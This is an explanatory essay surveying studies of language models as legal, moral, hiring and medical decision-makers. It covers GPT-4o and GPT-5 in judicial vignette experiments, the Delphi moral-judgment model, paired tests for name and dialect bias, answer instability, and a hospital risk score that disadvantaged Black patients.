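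GPT-4o resembles the students in the table, but it did not strictly follow precedent. It still upheld three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favored overturning them. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned from its training text that appeal courts usually uphold decisions. If so, it was relying on a general pattern that has no bearing on this appeal.

The evidence about the judges is thin. Nearly all of their apparent sympathy comes from one version of the case, which paired the sympathetic defendant with a precedent for upholding the conviction. Only 40% of the judges upheld it in that version, compared with between 83% and 100% in the other three. Each version had only about eight judges, so a few votes could change the pattern. The defendants also differed in both nationality and remorse, so the experiment can't show which the judges responded to.

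### Trying to make GPT-4o decide like a judge

Posner and Saran next tried to make GPT-4o reproduce the judges' pattern by changing its instructions. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so the precedent and the defendant barely affected its prediction.

The researchers then told the model that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should do the same. In its written reasons, the model now mentioned the general's work for reconciliation, but only to say that it did not excuse the crimes. The defendant's character still had no significant effect on the model's decisions, and, oddly, the effect of precedent disappeared.

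A third attempt used a law-review article by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that, in the war-crimes appeal, two of these judges would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to choose. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "realist", it wrote about policy and the nature of modern war, but used both to defend the result that the precedent supported.

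How sympathetic the defendant was affected GPT-4o's answers under only one change of role, when it was asked as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards behaving like the judges. By their own description, however, the model was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

They also repeated the original experiment with newer models and different settings. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', but the gap from the students could still be large. Gemini 3 Pro's rates, for example, differed from the students' by an average of 33 points and from the judges' by about 60. Some models that could read the full documents did show a sympathy effect, so GPT-4o's summaries may have removed the details that would have produced one.

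### A car accident and two states' laws

Unlike a war-crimes appeal, the case in the second experiment was an ordinary one for an American judge. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages after a car crash. The plaintiff had been severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

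The researchers varied three things, each with two settings, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions:

- **The court.** Wyoming has a rule: apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard: apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
- **The place.** The accident happened in Kansas or in Nebraska, and both people always lived in the other state. The two courts should therefore reach opposite answers on the same facts.
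- **The people.** Either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic, for instance a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same documents word for word, 25 times in each version.

| Court and facts | Expected answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
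| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, both lived in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, both lived in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and 32 of the 61 judges (52%) did. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges scored lower partly because 48 of them received the South Dakota standard, which judges followed less often. Giving all eight versions equal weight raises their score to about 61%.

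The judges followed Wyoming's rule 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard 46% of the time, but this is weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. The two states' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard points to the place where the people lived. A judge who simply thinks that the law of the accident's location should apply will therefore appear to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. In all, 36 of the 61 judges chose the law of the accident's location, though it was the expected answer for only 13. To separate form from content, researchers would also need to test a rule that points to the shared home state and a standard that points to the accident's location. The comparison is also weak because only 13 judges were under the rule. A draft of the study, *Law Matters–Less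 Than We Thought* (2021), by Klerman and Spamann, had reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more, but the published version calls the evidence weak at best.

Posner and Saran ran the same test on seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%, slightly below the judges. Posner and Saran attribute the high scores to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and scored higher than two models that are.

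GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state every time, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Its score alone does not show this pattern. It would have received a perfect score in an experiment with only South Dakota cases.

### Errors or discretion?

Posner and Saran doubt that judges erred every time they departed from the expected answer in South Dakota. The standard tells judges to consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. Posner and Saran think the standard may permit this. If it does, the scores of 52% for judges and 100% for models overstate the gap between them.

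The judges' written reasons count against a general defence of this kind. In South Dakota, 26 judges gave the unexpected answer, and 14 of them argued that the two people lived in different states. They did, but only because the driver had moved after the accident, and the legal test is where people lived when it happened. So more than half of the unexpected answers rested at least partly on a legal mistake.

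But the mistakes seem to have favored the plaintiff. Judges gave the unexpected answer in 17 of 23 cases when it spared her the cap, and in only 9 of 25 when it imposed the cap. Confusion about addresses doesn't explain that difference. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages, and that a loose standard gave them cover to avoid doing so. In Wyoming, the two judges who avoided the cap, contrary to the rule, both openly appealed to a public-policy exception. Klerman and Spamann had not expected this pattern, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

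On the realist view, such departures can improve the law. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of this type. Kansas's did so in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the experiment, so those who avoided the cap reached the result that Kansas law would soon require. But judges with identical files gave different answers, so $500,000 depended on which judge the plaintiff drew. GPT-5 would have treated every such plaintiff alike, including those for whom a formalist answer is unjust.

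Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided the war-crimes appeal as students did and nobody thinks that students make better judges than professionals. This doesn't follow, because students may be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at setting aside a defendant's charm. The experiment can't settle the matter because it has no measure of a good outcome. In bail cases, by contrast, researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court.

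GPT-5's perfect score in the second experiment is limited evidence of flexibility. The model applied both a rule and a standard correctly from the documents alone, which is evidence of broad coverage. But the experiment shows little about discretion, because the scoring counts every departure from the expected answer as an error. Testing discretion would require cases in which people broadly agree that the formal answer is wrong.

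### The official story

Posner and Saran's main explanation for the models' formalism is that the models learned law from what judges write. Judges present their decisions as the result of legal rules, and textbooks and civics lessons repeat this "official story". If sympathy influenced the judges in the first experiment, they did not show it in their written reasons, so a model trained on a million such opinions would not learn it from them.

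The college faces the same choice of training data. A model fitted to the officers' decisions would learn to mark down women, as they did. A model fitted only to their rejection letters, which mention grades and subjects, might learn the criteria the officers claimed to use. The bias a model inherits depends on which record the engineers choose. Here the letters could produce the fairer model, even though they are a less honest record of how the officers decided.

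This account fits GPT-4o's behaviour as a "realist", when it used policy arguments to justify the formal result, but it fits the differences between models less well. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout all tended to avoid the damages cap, as the judges did, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. A third of GPT-4o's 21 wrong answers included the missing cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska, but none of the 17 judges who chose Nebraska mentioned it as a reason. Developers probably trained all these models on much the same legal texts, so the texts alone are unlikely to explain why the newest ones behave differently. Posner and Saran also mention rules of conduct that developers build into their models. More simply, the newer models may be better at following a long legal argument to the answer that the documents support. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, for example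 by training one model on verdicts and another on opinions.

In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner added the objection that a model cannot reliably explain itself, because its stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The first experiment suggests that this is also true of judges. Posner also argued that human judges belong to a system of courts that answer to each other and to political pressure. That is harder to match with a better model.

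### Delphi, a model trained on verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi mainly on people's verdicts about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They built it at the Allen Institute for AI from an existing language model and the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. They assembled the collection from earlier datasets and enlarged it by rewriting entries, for instance turning statements into questions. When a user types a situation, Delphi gives a short verdict. For example, it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

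In the journal version, published four years later as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi matched people's judgments on 92.8% of new examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples in the prompt. The comparison favours Delphi, since its training and test examples come from the same sources and reflect the same kind of annotator. Still, Delphi had no hand-written rule about bears and children, and it also did better than GPT-3 on 259 situations the researchers wrote themselves.

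The variety of the training examples again mattered more than their number. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of the training examples and 93.2% with all of them. Training on a mix of simple actions, such as "speaking", and detailed ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7%, while training on a set seven times as large that contained only simple actions gave 87.1%.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, giving 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement in Delphi's answers as bias. The disagreement rate was 1.3% overall but 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, with the strongest bias against poor and homeless people. It was zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall rate fell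 to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore reflect how the world treats poor people rather than how Delphi's annotators think it should treat them. A user who asks for a moral verdict can't tell which of the two the answer reflects.

Other changes of wording exposed cruder faults. After Delphi's public release in October 2021, users quickly got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and the developers added warnings and updated the model. The Carnegie Council found that Delphi classed spending $15 on one's children's Christmas presents as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with standard questionnaires on moral attitudes. In early tests on one part of a questionnaire, its answers agreed with every statement and rephrasing and rejected almost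 every direct negation, so the researchers had to add milder forms of disagreement to get informative results. Its answers also seemed to treat "sometimes" as a weaker form of "always", whereas people usually take "sometimes" to imply "but not always".

Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's answers gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, a ranking typical of American liberals. They expected roughly this result because Delphi's annotators were largely white, educated and American. Jiang and colleagues report a similar limit. Delphi classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it offensive.

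In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that Delphi can only approximate the average opinion of the people who supplied its data, and that people develop their ethics by arguing against the prevailing opinion. They add that a system that answers "it's wrong" also prescribes behavior, whatever its developers intended. Sheppard makes a similar complaint about predicting jury verdicts. Jiang and colleagues accept part of the criticism. In their 2025 paper, they describe Delphi as a predictor of US participants' moral judgments and say it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

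The researchers also tried two repairs. In the first, annotators checked Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and the researchers added the results to the training data. Delphi's disagreement with the human-rights sentences fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second repair combined Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral principles, such as a rule against killing, and searched for the most consistent overall answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on situations that users had written to fool Delphi and fell by 2.0% on the ordinary cases in the Norm Bank, though part of that fall may reflect less agreement with the annotators' own prejudices.

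### What the experiments leave out

A vignette experiment, in which people decide a short invented case, lets researchers change one fact and fix the expected answer in advance. But it leaves out much of real judging. The judges in the car-accident study had less than an hour, no clerks and no colleagues to consult. Another judge had already settled the facts, so they didn't have to decide whether a witness was lying. Their decisions affected no real person, and no higher court would review them.

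The sample sizes also are not comparable, because the 61 judges are different people with different careers and views, whereas the 200 runs of GPT-5 are one model answering repeatedly. Those runs show how consistently GPT-5 decides this case, but not how it would do on other disputes. Other researchers have found that models can change their answers when asked the same legal question again. Neither experiment changed a party's race or sex while keeping everything else the same, so a perfect score for following the law is no evidence that a model is free of inherited bias.

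Both experiments also had the model decide alone, which is not how American judges mostly use AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 from 1,738 serving federal judges and received 112 replies (22.3%) in December 2025. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%). About a fifth formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy.

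These figures could still have selection bias despite the random sampling, because the judges chose whether to answer. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had used AI, the share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to generalize about appeal courts. Even so, dozens of federal judges now read a model's research before they decide, and neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tested how that changes their decisions.

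## Tests that change one detail of a case

The two defendants in Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes appeal differed in more than one way. Researchers avoid this problem with a paired test, in which they give a model two copies of a file that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare the answers.

Suppose the college runs 100 old applications through its model twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The model admits 46 applicants under both names, 14 only under the man's name and two only under the woman's. It therefore admits 60 applicants under the man's name and 48 under the woman's. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 48/60 = 0.80. US agencies apply a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The college's ratio is exactly at the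 threshold and would fall below it if the model admitted one fewer applicant under the woman's name.

When employers select few people, even a small gap between two groups' selection rates can produce a low ratio between them. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. According to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), about 6.5% of the CVs with Black-sounding names led to a callback, and the rate for White-sounding names was 50% higher. The gap was only 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio was about 0.67.

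### CV studies that disagree

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, with opposite results. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers as CLIP does. They added names to more than 500 CVs, ranked the CVs by their similarity to each job advert and kept the top 10%. They counted a test as favouring a group if its names appeared among the selected CVs significantly more often than the other group's.

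An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). They assigned qualifications at random instead of matching CVs in pairs, which also keeps qualifications similar across groups in a sample this large. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of CVs for real job postings and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. Karvonen and Marks also asked whether to interview each candidate, but added details about the company (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025).

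| Study | Models | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | White names won 85.1% of tests, Black names 8.6% | Men's names won 51.9%, women's 11.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (2023) | White names ahead by 2.1 points | Men ahead by 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models (12 for sex) | From no clear gap to Black names ahead by 3.0 points | From no clear gap to women ahead by 5.8 points |
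| VoxDev | GPT-3.5, one of five tested | Compared with White men, Black men 1.4 points behind and Black women 1.7 ahead | White women 1.4 points ahead of White men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Three commercial and four open-weight models | Black candidates ahead by up to 12 points | Women ahead, usually by less |

White names won 85.1% of Wilson and Caliskan's tests, but that figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was. The result also depended on the researchers' choice of names. To mirror the US population, they had chosen White names about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names. With equally common names, Black names won 51.9% of the tests and White names 22.2%. The first test had therefore changed both race and the rarity of the name. A real applicant with a rare name is still at a disadvantage, but engineers who want to fix the problem need to know that rarity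 is part of the cause.

The results for GPT-3.5 also conflict. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men, while An and colleagues found that it favoured women. One team asked the model for a yes-or-no answer and the other asked for a score, and they may have used different versions of the model. A single test therefore can't show that a model generally favours men.

Averages can also conceal a bias. In An and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. With equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates would average 0.04 points above White men, and White candidates as a group 0.11 above. A test of race alone would find a gap of only 0.07 points, because the penalty for Black men and the bonus for Black women nearly cancel. Even differences this small on a 100-point scale matter near a cut-off. The percentages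 in the table assume an employer who advances everyone with a score of 80 or more, about 35% of applicants.

A model can treat two names alike and still score a CV differently when it has a name than when it has none. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless ones. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower under both men's and women's names than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher under both.

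In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or sex. Of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured White names, though two of the nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. On this test, the older bias towards White names has gone, but many models have a similar or smaller bias in the other direction.

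### Adding company details, and a repair inside the model

Karvonen and Marks first ran simple tests in which the instructions told the models not to discriminate, and found gaps of about two points or less. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and kept the instructions against bias. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by six to nine points. For the open-weight Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from two points to 11.

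The careers page included phrases that welcomed people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. But when the researchers deleted these phrases, gaps of a similar size remained. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step made the gap disappear, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore could not assume that a prompt tested in one setting would work in another.

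The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex. The judges in the war-crimes experiment likewise never mentioned the defendant's character in their reasons.

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal calculations. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about White people. After rescaling, the difference between the averages gave a direction, u, along which the model's representation of race varies. They then applied this edit at every layer:

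v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v,u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about White people average 3 and texts about Black people average 1, then b is 2. The edit moves a CV at 2.7 and a CV at 1.4 to 2, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers made a separate edit for sex in the same way.

The edits reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than one. The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edits also worked on real CVs. They even reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, which would still be on the CV if an employer deleted the name.

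On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma-3 models. The first two results are evidence against the claim that removing a fault always reduces flexibility, at least where flexibility means broad knowledge. The experiment did not test tasks where a person's sex matters, such as some diagnoses, and an edited model might still do worse on them. An employer who rents a commercial model cannot make such edits, because they require access to the model's weights.

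### Dialect

A name is an obvious thing to test, and developers may have trained their models to treat names fairly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested dialect, a less obvious clue. They paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy" and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

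Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the adjectives most strongly linked to the group were all positive. When they gave the models text in African American English without mentioning race, the strongest adjectives were all negative. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

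In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. These percentages don't measure the effect of dialect alone, because they combine texts matched in meaning with unmatched tweets that also differed in subject, though the researchers found similar results for both kinds. The percentages also don't show how often a model would treat a real defendant unfairly, since no court would decide a case from a single tweet.

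Later models show the same difference in how they respond to names and dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports tests that Törnberg ran early that year on 19 models released before 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given the same text, every model rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of three percentage points. But every model also rated writers as less hireable when their text was in African American English, by an average of 31 points. An employer who tested only names could conclude that all 19 models slightly favour Black applicants.

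The dialect test used only 15 pairs of short introductions to measure hireability, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain. The test's largest gap, 77 points, was in whether a text sounded professional. A model might be correctly predicting that many employers expect standard English at work. That defence is weaker for ratings of intelligence, where 16 of the 19 models rated speakers of the dialect lower for texts with the same content.

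### Medical recommendations

Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes.

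A review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, adds that the models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than the reference group. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. Depending on the label, a patient can therefore receive too little care or unnecessary care, and a measure that treats more care as better would count the unnecessary care as an advantage.

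Medical tests of this kind need more thought than tests of names on CVs, because a patient's background is sometimes relevant. Homelessness, for example, affects whether someone can recover safely after leaving hospital. Omar and colleagues found no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for the differences they measured. Their study was published in April 2025, so it can't show whether current models do the same.

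### Rewording, reordering and asking again

Researchers can test brittleness in the same way, by changing something that should make no difference. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, instead repeated identical questions. They wrote 500 questions based on American appeals in which one of the judges had disagreed with the others, and asked each model every question 20 times, using the settings that should make the answers as repeatable as possible. If a model chose one party 14 times and the other six times, its stability on that question was 14/20, or 70%. They called a model unstable on any question where its stability was below 100%.

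Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The early reasoning model o1 was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was asked, though its settings could not be made as repeatable. Possible causes of the instability include tiny differences in how separate servers round numbers. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound reasoning, and the answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument.

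All four models are now old. GPT-5, a newer model, was perfectly consistent in Klerman and Spamann's car-accident case. But that case had an expected answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose questions on which judges disagreed.

Instability also complicates tests for bias, because a model may give different answers to two copies of a CV even if the name has no effect. Chance variation should favour each group about equally often. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 accepted only the White-named CV in 953 pairs and only the Black-named CV in 443. The difference between these counts is the evidence of bias, and dividing it by the 24,024 pairs gives the gap of 2.1 percentage points.

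Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested the order of the options and the wording of the instructions. Models that had to choose between two people without enough information sometimes wrote that they were choosing at random. The researchers then checked what happened when the two people swapped places. A model that chooses the same option letter both times is responding to the order, while one that chooses the same person has a preference.

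In scenarios about who should receive some advantage, a Llama 4 model chose the same person in only 35% of cases when the order of the people changed, so the order usually decided the answer. The newer Qwen3.6-35B chose the same person in 79% of cases. The Llama result mainly shows brittleness and the Qwen result mainly shows bias, although both models described their choices as random.

The researchers also tested some of the models with 54 versions of the instructions. Step-by-step reasoning made the results more consistent across wordings, but it also made the models more biased by strengthening their preferences when they had to choose between two people.

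Some changes of wording should affect the answer. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models answered as imaginary job seekers. When a job advert contained subtly exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest scores, about 6.8 out of 10, when answering as Black job seekers. The differences between men and women were negligible. Real job seekers might also lose interest in such a job, so the lower scores are not necessarily a fault.

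### Why the score depends on the test

Marcuzzi and colleagues' main experiment compared two ways of asking about people. A school needs a maths teacher, and the model can either say whether to hire Mary and separately whether to hire James, or choose between them. They measured the difference with a parity gap:

parity gap = average of (preference for one group − preference for the other)

If the model answers yes to both Mary and James every time, the gap is 0. If it chooses James 80% of the time when it has to pick one, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A gap of 1 means it always chooses the same group.

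The table shows the approximate gap between men and women for two models on three kinds of question. Both models reasoned step by step.

| Question | Llama 3.1 70B, one at a time | Llama 3.1 70B, side by side | Qwen3.6-35B, one at a time | Qwen3.6-35B, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a stereotype apply when the facts don't settle it? | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Who should receive an advantage? | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
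| Who is more likely to have written a toxic sentence? | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Llama 3.1 looks almost perfectly fair when researchers ask about an advantage for one person at a time, but it strongly favours women when asked to choose between a man and a woman. Qwen3.6 shows almost no gap on either version of that question, yet both models attribute nearly all the toxic sentences to men when they have to choose. An overall score for "gender bias" would depend on which of these questions the researchers included.

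Part of the increase comes from forcing a choice. If two candidates are otherwise identical, a model with a very slight preference for James may choose him every time, just as a college's yes-or-no rule can turn a small difference in probability into opposite decisions. A parity gap near 1 therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but doesn't show that it would outweigh a real difference in qualifications. When Marcuzzi and colleagues gave the models enough information to work out the right answer, the two ways of asking no longer produced significantly different results.

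This may also help explain why the CV studies disagree. Wilson and Caliskan ranked candidates against each other, so small differences in similarity could decide who reached the top 10%, whereas Gao and colleagues asked about one candidate at a time. Karvonen and Marks also asked about one candidate at a time, but the bias returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10%, which implies a comparison with other applicants.

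Marcuzzi and colleagues say that allowing the models to decline to answer had a marginal effect on the preferences in the answers they still gave. That is true of some of their tests but not all. On the stereotype questions in the table, nine of ten models became less biased in their remaining answers, and Qwen3.6's gap fell from 0.34 to 0.05. On another set of stereotypes, drawn from Reddit, Qwen3.6's gap rose from 0.69 to 0.82.

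*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with tweets in African American and standard English. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. DeepSeek-V3's bias was on average 52% larger when it rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately.

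In these comparisons, naming the dialect often made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are more positive when race is explicit, but both results can be right because the tests differed. Hofmann and colleagues removed the dialect and asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the dialect and added a label to it. A model could generate positive descriptions of the group and still give a low rating to a tweet labelled as African American English.

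Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in Llama 3.1 8B by training it to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model rated the versions separately, the bias fell for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others, including intelligence. When it rated them side by side, the bias fell for four traits and grew for eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

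Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend asking a model about people one at a time where possible. But an employer with one vacancy still has to compare the candidates. If it ranks them by their separate scores, a difference of a fraction of a point can again decide who gets the job.

### Inherited from text or added later

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Developers then train it further, for instance by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the kinds they prefer. The model inherits bias from the text only in the first stage. The second stage can weaken or reverse that bias, or add a new one.

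A paired test on the finished model measures the combined effect of its training stages. If pretraining gives a model a four-point preference for White names and later training shifts it four points the other way, the test will show no gap, just as it would if neither stage had any effect.

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training explains why models stopped favouring White names and often began to favour Black ones. This would fit the sequence from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, but OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining text and the model's design. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected name-based hiring bias because auditors can easily detect it, and did less about dialect bias. That would explain why the same 19 models favour Black names and penalise African American English, but Törnberg did not test it by retraining a model.

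Hofmann and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after test by comparing GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They rated the adjectives that the models linked to African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked about the group directly, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When they used only dialect, it stayed close to −1.1, with no significant change. This is good evidence that the newer model's positive statements did not reflect a change in how it responded to dialect. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the feedback, because the two models may differ in other ways.

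For dialect, both stages may contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which African American English made up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters removed it disproportionately. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during later training, often give higher scores to standard English.

To separate the two causes, researchers would need four models: two pretrained on different text, and a copy of each with the same later training. They would also need a test that works before and after that training, since a model that has only been pretrained may not answer yes or no when asked. Comparing the probabilities of words, as Hofmann and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. But outsiders usually can't retrain commercial models, and companies often release only the finished version. Without comparing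 the four models, a developer may try to fix the wrong stage of training. If the reward model causes most of the penalty for African American English, adding more of the dialect to the pretraining text could leave much of that penalty in place.

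## Deployed systems measured in use

Most of the CVs and court cases in paired tests are invented, so nobody can check whether a rejected candidate would have done the job well. Once an organisation uses a model on real people, researchers can compare its scores with what happened next, and check whether patients with the same score were equally ill or whether defendants with high scores went on to commit crimes. But the records may contain outcomes for only some people, and researchers can reasonably count a model's errors in more than one way.

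### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients for this help if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

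The researchers had the model's inputs, its scores and its training label, along with medical records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. At the 97th percentile of the model's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same help, even though the developer had left race out of the inputs.

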